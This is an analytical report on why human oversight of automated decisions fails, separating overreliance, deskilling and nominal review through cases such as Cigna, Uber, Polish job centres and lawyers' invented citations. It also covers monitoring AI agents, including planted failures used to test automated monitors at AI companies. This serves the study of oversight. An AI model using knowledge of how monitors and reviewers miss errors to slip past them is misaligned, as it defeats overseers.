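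Patients sued Cigna in July 2023, and in March 2025 federal judge Dale Drozd allowed part of the case to continue. The patients' insurance plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary, and Cigna argued that it met this requirement because its doctors controlled the PxDx algorithm. As Hilton (2025) reports in *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit*, Drozd rejected the idea that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". However, three plaintiffs could not pursue claims over PxDx because Cigna had provided evidence that it hadn't used the system to deny their insurance claims.

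Courthouse News reports that Drozd was ruling on a motion to dismiss. At that stage a judge asks whether the plaintiffs would have a case if their allegations were true, so the ruling doesn't establish what Cigna's doctors did. According to the parties' *Joint Stipulation* of August 2026, Cigna has handed over nearly 2.1 million pages of documents, and trial is set for 30 November 2027.

### Job centres in Poland

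In 2014, Polish job centres began using a system that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could apply for. About 30% were placed in the lowest category, for which job centres offered little help. Clerks could change the category, but early statistics reported in AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* show that they did so in just under 1 in 100 cases.

Most of the evidence suggests that working conditions and rules were to blame. Clerks mainly lacked the time to consider decisions in detail, but they also feared trouble with their supervisors if someone later questioned a change. HIIG, a German internet research institute, adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. In many areas the computer in effect decided, while in others staff used its result as one part of a broader assessment. Because the system was national, these differences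 suggest that local managers and habits mattered too.

The override rate may also understate the clerks' influence. During an interview, they had to match what the person said to fixed answers, such as a list of 22 obstacles to finding work. A clerk who wanted a different category could in principle choose a different answer, and the system would record no override.

### Uber and Ola drivers

In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on three linked cases that drivers had brought against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. Uber had deactivated some drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. It said staff in Cracow had investigated each case by hand after the system flagged possible fraud.

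According to WageIndicator's *April 2023* (2023), Uber failed to persuade the court that the investigations were much more than "a purely symbolic act". Nobody had spoken to the drivers, and the court had no examples of Uber contacting a driver after a temporary block and using the conversation to decide the case. Fountain Court Chambers (2023), which includes a lawyer who assisted the drivers, notes that a lower court had accepted Uber's argument about human review.

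Because the court treated the deactivations as solely automated, the drivers had a right to information about how Uber had decided on them. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) adds that Uber couldn't withhold relevant information by calling it a trade secret. In October 2023, another court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for failing to comply, as Faragher (2023) reports in *Uber fined after 'robo-firing' drivers*.

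The ruling shows that Uber couldn't prove its review was real. This is weaker evidence than a measurement of what the reviewers did, because they may have done more than Uber could demonstrate. But the arrangement was clearly flawed, because a reviewer who never hears from the driver can't learn of an innocent explanation. We don't know whether the staff in Cracow also deferred to the system.

### What override and appeal rates can't prove

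The Polish override rate sounds damning, but reviewers should rarely override a system that is rarely wrong. Suppose reviewers override 10 of 1,000 recommendations, and all 10 overrides are right:

| Wrong recommendations in 1,000 | Overrides | Share of errors corrected |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 50 | 10 | 20% |
| 200 | 10 | 5% |

An override rate of 1% is perfect in the first case and dismal in the third. Telling these cases apart requires an independent estimate of the system's error rate. In Poland, 44% of local job centres said profiling was useless in their daily work, and 80% said the system should change. This suggests that staff disagreed with more than 1% of the results. But a useless category isn't necessarily wrong, and there may be no agreed right answer about which group a person belongs in.

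A reasonable-looking override rate can also hide empty review. Suppose recruitment software recommends interviewing 300 candidates and rejecting 1,700. The manager rejects 200 of the 300 and never looks at the 1,700. The manager has overridden 10% of the 2,000 recommendations, but most candidates had no human review. Employers should count overrides of recommended approvals separately from overrides of recommended refusals.

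Appeals have a different weakness because the people who appeal aren't a random sample. They may have stronger cases, more money at stake or more knowledge of the system. Most people don't appeal. OPB, a US public broadcaster, reports that US insurers issued more than 49 million denials in 2021 and that customers appealed about 0.2% of them. Cigna expected appeals against 5% of PxDx refusals.

After the Cigna investigation, US congresswoman Cathy McMorris Rodgers wrote to the company about its refusals. ProPublica reports that about 80% of certain refusals to authorise treatment in advance were overturned. Rodgers argued that if that rate was at all typical of Cigna's other business, PxDx was making patients pay for care their insurance should cover.

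That inference is weak because PxDx deals with payment after treatment, and a high success rate on appeal is little evidence of how many unchallenged refusals were wrong. Suppose an insurer refuses 10,000 claims, 500 patients appeal and 400 win. If every appeal was decided correctly, the number of wrong refusals could be anywhere from 400 to 9,900. The insurer could narrow this range by having doctors re-examine a random sample of the 9,500 refusals that nobody appealed. If 30 of 200 were wrong, the best estimate would be about 1,825 wrong refusals among all 10,000.

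A successful appeal doesn't prove that the first review was empty, because the patient may have sent in new evidence. If few appeals succeed, that may be because the second reviewers are as careless as the first. Van Terheyden lost his appeal within Cigna and won only when his case reached someone outside the company.

### Green's argument against relying on human oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, argues that governments shouldn't treat human review as the main protection against bad algorithms. He surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents. Twenty restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised human discretion and seven called for meaningful human involvement. His argument runs as follows:

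1. These policies assume that people can correct an algorithm's errors and take account of circumstances it ignores.
2. People can't do this reliably.
3. A safeguard that doesn't work makes flawed algorithms look safe and shifts the blame for their mistakes to frontline staff.
4. Government agencies should therefore have to justify an algorithm, and any human oversight of it, before they use it.

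#### Can people do the checks?

Green cites evidence of people trusting algorithms too much and too little. Police in London judged facial recognition matches to be correct three times as often as they were. US judges often overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, which kept more people in jail. Green also sees a contradiction in agencies adopting an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then asking the same staff to check its predictions.

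Experiments with professionals partly support this premise. When Dell'Acqua's recruiters overrode the stronger AI, they were usually wrong. But the West Point cadets rarely followed wrong advice, and physicians in Pakistan did better when a traffic-light signal marked doubtful answers. Green himself cites an evaluation in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. People are unreliable checkers, but a reviewer who catches a third of the errors while creating few new ones may still be well worth having.

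The Cigna case supports the claim that organisations often don't provide the conditions for review. It doesn't support the second premise, because if Cigna never gave the doctors the files, the case can't show whether they are bad at spotting wrong refusals. The difference matters for the remedy, because better conditions would help the doctors but wouldn't overcome a limit on human ability.

#### Does oversight make bad systems look safe?

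In *State of Wisconsin v. Loomis*, one of Green's examples, the state's Supreme Court let judges consider a computer-generated risk score when sentencing, as long as they used their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green argues that there is no reason to use scores if they can't change sentences, and that if they can, the court needed to ask whether they were accurate and fair enough.

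Another example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the police disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. Green argues that the chief and the technology companies were more responsible, because they chose to use a system that the chief admitted was wrong 96% of the time.

Later cases support Green's point that organisations use reviewers as a defence. Employers told the ICO that their managers made the decisions, Cigna pointed to its doctors, and Uber pointed to its staff in Cracow. Many US states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer refuses it on medical grounds, so Cigna may have been able to use PxDx only because its doctors signed the refusals.

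However, the ICO and the Amsterdam court rejected this defence, and Drozd rejected Cigna's version of it at an early stage. The Uber drivers won because European law gives people rights when no human has really taken part in a decision. A rule about human involvement can expose empty review as well as encourage it, although the drivers had to sue and then appeal before they benefited.

#### Should institutions justify the system first?

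Green proposes that an agency should first have to show in writing that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and that evidence supports the planned human oversight. The public would then review this justification, and the agency could use the algorithm only after approval.

Poland offers some support for this approach. The clerks changed few results, but outside institutions brought about the end of the system. The national audit office found it ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The human rights commissioner took it to the Constitutional Court, which ruled in 2018 that parliament should have decided what data the system could use. The government then moved to abolish it by December 2019. Under Green's proposal, this scrutiny would have come before the system's five years of use. But the court objected to the procedure rather than the accuracy of the categories, so a properly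 drafted law might have kept the system in use.

Others would rather improve human review. In the opinion article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, the social psychologist Spatola (2026) agrees that a human presence can be "procedural theater". But he wants agencies to test whether staff can still spot a system's failures after repeated use, monitor overreliance and make sure staff can use their right to override. He also points out that an agency can complete an impact assessment without finding out whether its reviewers can scrutinise anything. If so, Green's written justifications could become as empty as the reviews they were meant to replace.

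The two positions are closer than they look. Green wouldn't abolish human oversight, and he accepts that better design could improve it, for example by having people decide provisionally before they see the algorithm's suggestion. He mainly wants agencies to prove that oversight works before they rely on it, and Spatola's tests could provide that proof. Approving a system in advance also can't correct a mistake about one person. If the benefits office's system treats a claimant's back pay as monthly income, someone still has to open the file and notice the error.

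### Overseeing agents

AI agents make review harder because people have to check a series of actions as well as a result. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026), published in July by the research institute Data & Society, describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents do ordinary research tasks. It distinguishes between auditing an agent's work afterwards, monitoring the work as it happens and steering the agent before it starts.

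Auditing an AI agent's method can catch mistakes even when its answer is correct. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used a single fly to represent them all. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the answer passed the laboratory's automatic check. The researchers found the problem only when they examined how the agent had reached its answer.

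Examining an AI system's work takes time. Passi and Singh cite a system of five agents that had to work out which two US presidential birthplaces were farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words, which would take about half an hour to read. Someone who only wanted the names of the two cities would probably find them faster without the agents.

Monitoring adds time pressure because the agent keeps working while the person reads. The laboratory's lead researcher relied on a few telling signs instead of trying to follow everything. For example, a walking fly's left and right legs alternate, so if a graph of their positions doesn't show this, something has already gone wrong. But some errors leave the graph looking normal. If an agent overlooks that one programming language numbers items from zero and another from one, it can attach every label to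 the wrong video frame.

Steering reduces the need for later checks by limiting what an agent may do or telling it how to work. The laboratory's scientists debated how much to specify. In a small experiment, an agent did slightly worse with minimal instructions, but detailed ones made it more expensive to run. Detailed instructions also take longer to write, which can defeat the purpose of delegating the work.

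Passi and Singh conclude that companies tend to give users ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval requests, without helping them understand what the agent is doing. The finding is plausible, but the detailed evidence comes from one laboratory whose staff were there to find agents' faults, and people with ordinary deadlines probably check less than they did.

Anthropic's records show that experienced users of Claude Code often turn off approval requests, but they don't show how carefully people consider the requests they do see. Even a very high approval rate would be ambiguous, like a low override rate, because most of an agent's requests may be harmless.

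### Remedies for nominal oversight

The ICO gives employers a choice between meaningfully involving a person in the decision about every candidate and accepting that the decisions are automated, in which case they must provide the legal safeguards, such as the right to contest them. Accepting that the decisions are automated is better than pretending that a person makes them, because a rejected candidate who thinks a manager has already read her application may not ask for a person to look at it.

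An organisation that chooses real review has to limit caseloads, and should base the limit on how long it takes to find the system's typical errors, not on how many cases are waiting. If the benefits office doesn't have time for a ten-minute check of every file, it could give priority to refusals. Suppose the system recommends refusing 15 of a caseworker's 60 daily files. Full checks on those would take two and a half hours of a seven-hour day, leaving six minutes for each of the other 45. However, some families in those 45 files may be getting too little, and the caseworker may not notice in six minutes.

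A caseload limit gives reviewers time to check AI decisions but doesn't ensure that they will. The recruiter who saw no need to double-check her AI tool might not have checked it even with half as many candidates.

Reviewers also need protection when they disagree with the AI. The Polish clerks had the authority to change a category but feared the consequences. An office could stop scoring reviewers on speed and bar supervisors from penalising them for justified overrides. For AI agents, Passi and Singh recommend that organisations specify in advance who can stop a process, withdraw an agent's access or have it redo the work. They also recommend that organisations treat this oversight as part of people's jobs and provide the time, training and staff for it.

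Logged reasons can show whether a review took place. Uber might have fared better in court with records of what its staff had examined and whom they had spoken to. But many systems require reviewers to give reasons only when they disagree with the AI, which makes agreeing easier. Allegheny County requires both a written justification and a supervisor's approval for an override. Green suggests that researchers evaluate this rule, which might prevent careless overrides but could also deter good ones.

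A fairer rule would require a reason for accepting the system's recommendation as well as for rejecting it. Before accepting a recommended refusal, a caseworker could have to name the document that supports it. At 20 seconds each, 15 refusals a day would take five minutes. Staff might copy the system's explanation, so the reason should refer to something in the file that the recommendation doesn't mention.

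Outside auditors can check whether the reasons are true. Passi and Singh argue that organisations should secure access to logs and a right to independent assessment before they adopt an agent, so they don't depend on the supplier's goodwill after something goes wrong. Auditors should also decide a random sample of cases themselves without seeing the AI's recommendation. The sample has to include decisions that nobody overrode or appealed, because undiscovered errors will be among them.

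If auditors spend 50 hours examining 300 random decisions, at ten minutes each, and find no errors, they can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%. But an office that decides 6,000 claims a day could still be getting nearly 60 of them wrong, so it would need larger samples of the decisions that do the most harm, such as refusals for families facing eviction.

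## How to tell the three failures apart in a given case

An audit can show that caseworkers let 45 of 50 wrong recommendations through, but not which of the three failures was the cause. To find out, the office has to change one condition at a time and count how many errors people then catch.

### Each failure on its own

Overreliance can occur in someone who is skilled and has plenty of time. Imagine a pathologist with 20 years' experience who has an hour for each tissue sample. Working alone, she correctly estimates that 20% of the cells are tumour cells. The AI's estimate is 35%, and she changes hers to match without looking again. In the experiment by Rosbach and colleagues, experts with no time limit changed 19 right answers to wrong ones after seeing the AI's estimates.

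Deskilling can occur in someone who relies on AI sensibly. Suppose a radiologist used to spot 90% of fractures unaided but spots only 80% after years of working with AI. The AI spots 95% of fractures in adults and 60% in children. She follows it for adults and reads children's scans herself, which is right, leaving false alarms aside. She isn't overrelying, and nobody is preventing her from doing her job. But she now misses 20 in 100 children's fractures, twice as many as before.

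Oversight can be nominal even when the reviewer is able and sceptical. EDPS reports that some managers in Polish job centres prohibited advisers from overriding the system's categories. An adviser there could be certain a category was wrong and still be unable to change it. Experts who advise on a whole system can be in the same position. In 2020, the UK exams regulator Ofqual used an algorithm to standardise school grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual had set up an external advisory group, but the group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm.

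### The trainee who never had the skill

Suppose a trainee doctor accepts an AI system's wrong diagnosis. This is overreliance if she could reasonably have caught the mistake, for example by asking the supervisor in the next room. It isn't deskilling, because she never had the skill. If neither her own knowledge nor any available check would have revealed the mistake, it isn't overreliance either. If she also had enough time, information and authority, and no reason to hold back, the case fits none of the three failures. The hospital is still at fault, because it made someone unqualified the only check on the system.

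Errors that trainees make while using AI are therefore hard to interpret. *The AI Deskilling Paradox*, in Communications of the ACM, reports that law professors in Illinois found students more prone to critical errors when they used chatbots. The professors concluded that the technology could lead to widespread deskilling, especially among less experienced lawyers. But a student who makes a mistake with a chatbot may know the relevant rule and have failed to check the chatbot's answer, or may never have learned the rule. Giving the student a similar problem without the chatbot would help show which explanation is right.

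### The lawyer who filed invented citations

In June 2025, Steven Feldman, a lawyer defending a company in a New York trademark case, filed a brief that cited 60 cases, 14 of which didn't exist. In February 2026, federal judge Katherine Polk Failla ruled in *Flycatcher Corp. Ltd v. Affable Avenue LLC* that he had misused AI in this brief and two later filings.

Feldman said he had found cases through search engines and a research tool with AI features, then had AI programs check the brief in three rounds. He admitted he hadn't fully checked the citations himself. He said he had no time to go to the law library and had given up an expensive database subscription. Failla didn't believe much of his account, so we can't be sure how he prepared the brief.

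Overreliance best describes what Feldman did. Looking up a case is enough to discover that it doesn't exist, and another defendant's lawyer found the errors within two days. Failla noted that Feldman had admitted having a workable way to use the main legal databases, which were available at a bar association library.

Feldman's complaints about time and access are unconvincing as evidence of nominal oversight. He controlled what went into the brief, and as Failla pointed out, he could have left out any case he couldn't verify. Lack of time also doesn't explain why he carried on after she had warned him. His next filing attributed a quotation to a real case that didn't contain it. The one after that cited another non-existent case, although his own earlier letter had cited the right one.

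The ruling gives no reason to diagnose deskilling. Nobody compared Feldman's research skills before and after he began using AI, and it takes little skill to check whether a case exists.

It is also unclear whether he trusted AI too much. Failla found that he had acted in bad faith, because he knew or deliberately avoided learning that his methods would probably produce false citations. If so, teaching him that AI makes mistakes would have achieved little. She entered a default judgment, so his client lost without a decision on the merits.

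Two lawyers can be responsible for the same kind of error for different reasons. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* describes a Delaware case in which a judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules over a brief citing authorities invented by AI, but fined only two of them. The third accepted responsibility for the errors but said he had received the filing at the last minute. If he had no time to read it, his review was nominal, even if the lawyers who drafted the brief had overrelied on AI.

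### Three tests

In court cases, investigators have to reconstruct what happened from people's excuses. An organisation can get better evidence by testing its staff under different conditions, using files whose correct answers it already knows.

#### Switching the AI off

In this test, caseworkers decide files without seeing a recommendation. They have plenty of time and a reason to try hard, so the result measures what they can do unaided. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), which proposes a framework for overseeing AI in software security, recommends regularly measuring how many planted faults reviewers can find unaided.

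To detect deskilling, the office also needs an earlier result from the same people. If it didn't test its caseworkers before introducing AI, a comparison with caseworkers elsewhere who have never used the system is only a rough substitute. The test can't show whether people use their skill when a recommendation is on the screen.

This mainly takes staff time, a little over eight hours for 50 files at ten minutes each. Using closed files puts no claimant at risk. With live files, claimants lose whatever accuracy the AI adds, so someone should compare each decision with the AI's recommendation before the office sends the letter.

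#### Planting errors with ample time and authority

Here the caseworkers see recommendations, some of which are wrong. They can take as long as they need and override any recommendation. If they catch fewer errors than they could without the recommendations, the advice is the most likely cause, because nothing else is stopping them.

Comparing people's aided work with their unaided work is essential. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 items on which confidence was low. Help from an AI model made people much more accurate on the 46 items the model got right, but brought no meaningful gain on the 76 it got wrong. The paper interprets this as overreliance, and people did adopt the model's wrong answers more often than not. However, they might have got many of those items wrong without help, so a fall below their unaided score would be clearer evidence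 of overreliance.

As with any measure of overreliance, the office also has to count how many right recommendations the caseworkers reject.

A planted-error test probably overstates how many errors reviewers would catch in normal work, because people behave differently when they suspect a test (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*). If the office reuses the system's past mistakes to make the test realistic, staff may recognise them, so the office has to keep its collection secret and replace it from time to time.

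Planting errors in live work makes the test more realistic and has precedents. Pistillo and colleagues describe how the US Transportation Security Administration projects images of fictitious weapons onto airport screeners' live X-ray feeds. US clinical laboratories have to process samples with known but undisclosed results alongside real patients' samples. The ICO suggests "mystery shopping" exercises in which organisations give reviewers deliberately misleading information.

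These precedents don't settle whether it is ethical to plant errors in benefit claims. A screener who misses an imaginary weapon puts no passenger in danger, but if a caseworker misses a planted refusal, a family could lose its home. The office would have to guarantee that someone stops the refusal letter, and even then the family might wait longer for a decision. Disguising copies of closed files as new claims would be safer. In medicine, it is hard to justify attaching wrong advice to a real patient's case, because a doctor may act on it before anyone can intervene.

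Secret tests deceive staff, who may reasonably fear that their employer will use the results against them. The office could tell staff that it runs tests, but not when, and promise not to discipline anyone over the results. This is fairer, but it may make staff more alert than usual, and they may start rejecting correct recommendations in real claims because they suspect a test.

Even organisations that test their AI in this way may not test their people. Pistillo and colleagues report that outside testers have planted failures in AI agents' work to see whether automated monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI catch them. Nobody has published a comparable test of the employees who review what the monitors flag.

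#### Comparing real review with automatic approval

The last test compares the decisions reviewers made in their normal work with the decisions the office would have issued if it had accepted every recommendation. Independent experts work out the right answers, and the difference in accuracy between the two sets of decisions is what human review contributes in practice. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) calls for organisations to test reviewers' power in similar ways, including by examining afterwards whether reviewers were able to change outcomes.

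The office can get part of the answer quickly by having the experts start with the overrides, because real review and automatic approval give different results only when a caseworker overrides the system. Suppose caseworkers override 20 of 1,000 recommendations. The experts can examine those 20 files in three hours and 20 minutes. If 12 overrides corrected a mistake and eight created one, review produced four more correct decisions than automatic approval would have.

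Counting the errors that nobody caught takes much longer. The experts would have to decide all 1,000 files, which would take about 167 hours. If 1% of the recommendations were wrong, this would reveal only ten errors.

The comparison with automatic approval also doesn't show the cause of a poor result. Caseworkers may add nothing because they don't look, because they no longer know what to look for, or because their manager forbids overrides. The office needs the other two tests to tell these causes apart.

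Without such tests, planners have to guess how much reviewers contribute. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the use of AI to find mistakes in US food benefits and assumes that reviewers correct 80% of the real errors the AI flags. When staff review only flagged cases, 17 jurisdictions reach the simulation's target if reviewers correct 60% of those errors, and 21 reach it if reviewers correct all of them.

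### Fifty wrong recommendations

The benefits office can combine these test results to estimate how much each failure contributes. The figures in this example are invented.

Before the office introduced its AI system, it ran the system in the background and collected 50 files where its recommendation was wrong. Caseworkers who hadn't seen the recommendations decided 40 of these files correctly. Three years later, the office tests the same caseworkers on three more sets of 50 files, each as difficult as the first.

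| Conditions | Errors corrected, out of 50 | Corrections lost | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the AI system, unaided | 40 | | |
| Now, unaided, with ample time | 32 | 8 | Deskilling |
| Now, with the AI's advice, ample time and authority | 20 | 12 | Overreliance |
| Now, under real working conditions | 5 | 15 | The office's arrangement of the work |

In all, the caseworkers now miss 35 errors that they would have corrected before the AI arrived. They also miss ten that were too hard for them even then, so none of the three failures explains those. Review now corrects only five of the 50 errors that automatic approval would leave in place.

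This doesn't prove that the office would do better without AI. Suppose the 50 wrong recommendations came from a batch of 1,000, and unaided caseworkers would get 95 of the other 950 files wrong. They would make 113 mistakes (95 plus the 18 errors they now fail to correct), compared with 50 if the office approved every recommendation automatically.

The estimate for deskilling is the least certain. Low effort or some other change could explain part of the drop, and with 50 files in each test, a difference at least as large as that between 40 and 32 would arise by chance about 7% of the time. The other two drops are much less likely to be due to chance. The office would need four times as many files to halve the margin of error.

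#### Why the order of the tests matters

The split between overreliance and the arrangement depends on which the office tests first. Suppose it had also tested caseworkers without AI but under their usual time pressure, and they had decided 12 of the 50 files correctly. The same 35 lost corrections would then divide differently:

| What the office adds first | Deskilling | Overreliance | Arrangement |
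|---|---|---|---|
| The AI's advice | 8 | 12 | 15 |
| Real working conditions | 8 | 7 | 20 |

Overreliance looks smaller in the second row because hurried caseworkers reach fewer right answers on their own, so the AI's advice can overturn fewer of them. Neither row is more correct. Guo and colleagues also split lost performance by comparing a series of benchmarks, and any such split depends on the benchmarks chosen.

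Time pressure and reliance seem to interact. In *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024), participants under time pressure relied on AI advice more, and less appropriately, and their accuracy fell slightly. So in some of the 15 cases that the caseworkers no longer correct under real conditions, they might have trusted their own judgment if they had been less rushed.

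The office can't easily test deskilling last, because it no longer has caseworkers who have kept their old skill. Experienced recruits from an office without AI could only be rough substitutes for them.

The gains from the office's current position are the most useful figures for deciding what to fix. Giving caseworkers ample time and authority would raise the number of corrections from 5 to 20. Ending overreliance without changing their working conditions would raise it to 12. Doing both would raise it to 32, a gain of 27, which is more than the sum of the separate gains, 22.

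### Remedies that miss the cause

Warnings do little for a reviewer who has no time. Even a warning that ended overreliance would leave the benefits office with 38 of its 50 errors, unless it also showed caseworkers which files to look at.

Warnings can also fail where people have the means to check. The New York law firm Sullivan & Cromwell requires its lawyers to complete a training course before using AI. The course tells them to "trust nothing and verify everything", according to The Star's *AI ‘hallucinations’ created errors in court filing, top law firm says* (2026). In April 2026 the firm apologised to a judge for a filing with around three dozen errors, including invented passages from real cases. The firm said its lawyers hadn't followed its AI policies, but the reports don't explain why. We don't know how much time the lawyers had, so we can't tell whether they overrelied on AI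 or had too little chance to check it.

Courts have had similar trouble. Jennifer Walker Elrod (2026), chief judge of an appeal court, writes in *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* that invented citations have become a greater problem despite news stories, training and warnings from judges. Her court fined a lawyer $2,500 over a brief with 16 fabricated quotations. A few months before filing it, the lawyer had sworn in another case that her firm had discussed diligence and candour. Elrod cites a database that had identified 239 cases of invented material from US lawyers by February 2026. The growing number of cases doesn't prove that warnings have no effect, since more lawyers now use AI and courts know what to look for.

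More time doesn't restore a lost skill. Even with unlimited time, the caseworkers can't correct the eight errors they would once have caught. More time also doesn't stop people from deferring to the AI, as the pathology experiment showed.

Penalties can increase effort without improving judgment. When participants in the performance-pressure experiment stood to lose money, they spent 40% longer on their first answers but didn't rely on the AI's advice any more appropriately.

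Retraining the caseworkers to work out claims might, by contrast, bring their unaided score back to 40, but they could use little of this skill while they had to clear sixty files a day.

The wrong remedy can also make results worse. If a hospital mistook the radiologist's deskilling for overreliance, it might tell her to trust her own judgment more. She would then miss 20 of every 100 fractures in adults, instead of the five that the AI misses. She needs practice, and in the meantime her adult patients are better off if she keeps following the AI.

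A mandatory second review can't be relied on to fix all three failures. Sullivan & Cromwell already had one, and it also missed the invented citations, according to Insurance Journal (2026). Feldman ran three rounds of AI checks, but they could not replace reading the cases.

In the benefits office, a second review could even reduce the number of errors caught. Without more staff, reading every file twice would halve the time for each reading. The first caseworker might also check less carefully because a colleague will look later, and the colleague might assume the first has done the work. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* proposes, as a hypothesis to test, that when there are many decisions to approve, checking a sample properly will catch more errors than having someone approve each one. The hypothesis applies to actions that are limited in scope and that people can stop or reverse.

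If the office does want second reviews, it could reserve them for a sample of refusals before the letters go out. The second caseworker should have the full ten minutes and decide the claim before seeing the AI's recommendation or the first caseworker's answer.

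## How each failure can cause the others

Many people who worry about AI at work believe that overreliance, deskilling and nominal oversight reinforce one another. In their view, deferring to an AI system gives people less practice, so they lose skill and catch fewer errors, which makes review a formality and leads them to defer more.

The World Economic Forum article gives the example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing AI-drafted contracts instead of writing them. The lawyer may gradually lose the ability to notice when an important clause is missing. The article argues that better AI can weaken oversight because it takes over more of the practice that reviewers need. The article presents no new data on whether this happens, and the argument fails if any of its steps is wrong.

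### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) described most of this chain of failures in industrial plants where a computer ran the process and a human operator watched, ready to take over if something went wrong.

Bainbridge argued that experienced operators who have only been watching the computer may have become beginners again. A beginner who changes a setting by hand overshoots, corrects and overshoots again, while a skilled operator makes few adjustments and the process moves smoothly to its new level. Operators also have to take over when something has probably gone wrong with the process, so they need more skill than usual.

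Bainbridge thought the same was true of thinking skills. People recall knowledge quickly only if they use it often, and they learn how a process behaves by acting on it and seeing what happens. The automated plants of the time still had operators who had learned by running the process by hand, but the next generation would not have that experience.

Watching the computer is also hard. Even highly motivated people can't stay attentive for more than about half an hour to a display where little happens. Making operators write down the readings doesn't solve this, because people can copy numbers without noticing what they are. The computer may also use more information than anyone can follow, so the operator can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators rarely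 have to step in.

*Ironies of Automation* cites earlier experiments on attention and control, but it is mainly an argument and did not measure whether operators lost skill.

### An accounting firm that lost its skill

The most detailed account of the chain in office work concerns a Finnish accounting firm with nearly 1,000 employees. Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues first described the case in *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation* (2018). Their longer study, *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (2023), draws on 25 interviews with 16 people.

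Some of the firm's accountants dealt with fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery, which lose value over time. Finnish companies can record this loss, called depreciation, differently in their accounts and their tax returns, and accountants have to track the difference from year to year. In 2008 the firm bought software that calculated both figures and produced a report that looked just like the tax form. The software took over work similar to what AI takes over today, though the study doesn't describe it as that kind of AI.

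The software was so reliable that the accountants stopped checking its reports before sending them to the tax agency, although they were legally responsible for them. When the agency asked a question, one accountant copied out the answer the software suggested. The accountants rarely opened the feature that explained the software's calculations. As a safeguard, one accountant went to outside training and then taught the others. But nobody tested what the others had learned, and one of them recalled not paying attention because the software already handled the rules.

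In 2015 managers replaced the software with a general accounting system that lacked these functions. The accountants couldn't list everything the new system needed to do, because they didn't know everything the old one had done. The accountant with the outside training left soon afterwards. Some months later, clients and the tax agency began asking about figures that didn't match. For two years, according to the 2018 paper, nobody had recorded the differences in depreciation. The firm had to bring in consultants from the old software's supplier.

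The accountants then taught themselves the tax rules, reconstructed the old calculations in spreadsheets and wrote manuals. Managers made training compulsory. By mid-2017, the accountants' skills were clearly improving.

The two papers disagree about how long the firm had used the software. The first says over a decade and the second says seven years. Seven is probably right because it fits the more detailed timeline. A bigger weakness is that nobody tested the accountants before or after. The researchers relied on memories, and only four interviewees had experienced the loss of skill themselves. At least one of the four had never done this work by hand, so she is a case of never-skilling. The accountants also wanted the old software back, so they had a reason to emphasise how hard the work was without it.

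If the accountants' memories are accurate, the case supports the first half of the chain, in which deferring to the software leads to lost skill. It provides no evidence that lost skill let the software's mistakes through, because the software seems to have made hardly any. The firm's problems began when it stopped using the software.

### The evidence for each link

The evidence for a link is strong if researchers have changed the cause and measured the effect in professionals. It is moderate if they have only compared different people or measured something close to the effect, and weak if it consists mainly of arguments and interviews.

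#### Deferring reduces practice

There is moderate evidence that overreliance causes deskilling. Caseworkers get no practice at working out claims when they accept recommendations without opening the file, but they get as much practice as before if they work out the claim first. In Dell'Acqua's study, recruiters with a better AI spent less time on each application than those with a worse one, but no less than those without AI.

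In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work*, Ma, Koedinger and colleagues (2026) gave 20 professionals at a large technology company 30 minutes to work with an AI agent to build a model that predicts which employees will leave a company. Participants who left more decisions to the agent completed more of the task but could explain less of what it had built. However, participants chose how much to delegate, and knowing more about data science may have led some of them both to delegate less and to understand more.

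Overreliance accounts for very little of the lost practice. If the benefits office's system is right about 95% of claims and a caseworker accepts every recommendation unread, the system is wrong about only five of every 100 claims she doesn't work out herself. A colleague who spots those five errors at a glance never overrelies, but she loses almost as much practice. Appropriate reliance therefore doesn't protect workers from deskilling.

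#### Less practice reduces skill

The evidence of skill loss is strong for people who stop practising completely, but weak for professionals who use AI and still do some of the work themselves. The colonoscopy studies had conflicting results on whether doctors lost skill, and the patent lawyers who used AI for three months became better at working without it.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* surveyed students and academic staff at a German institute about their AI use three times over six months, with 21, 36 and then 23 participants. The share who thought they could check the answer to a difficult problem rose from 85.7% to 91.4%, then fell to 68.1%. The drop doesn't establish a loss of skill, because nobody tested whether participants could check an answer, people joined and left between surveys, and there was no comparison group. With so few participants, the difference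 between the first and last surveys could easily be due to chance.

Each survey also included four mathematical problems, and the share of right answers barely changed, at 75.0%, 76.1% and 72.3%. These scores can't rule out a loss of skill, because participants could use ChatGPT. Falling confidence might mean that people had become more realistic, though they were still far too confident. In the last survey, 94% of those who rated their solution to the hardest problem thought it was right, but only 48% of all answers submitted for that problem were.

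#### Less skill means fewer errors caught

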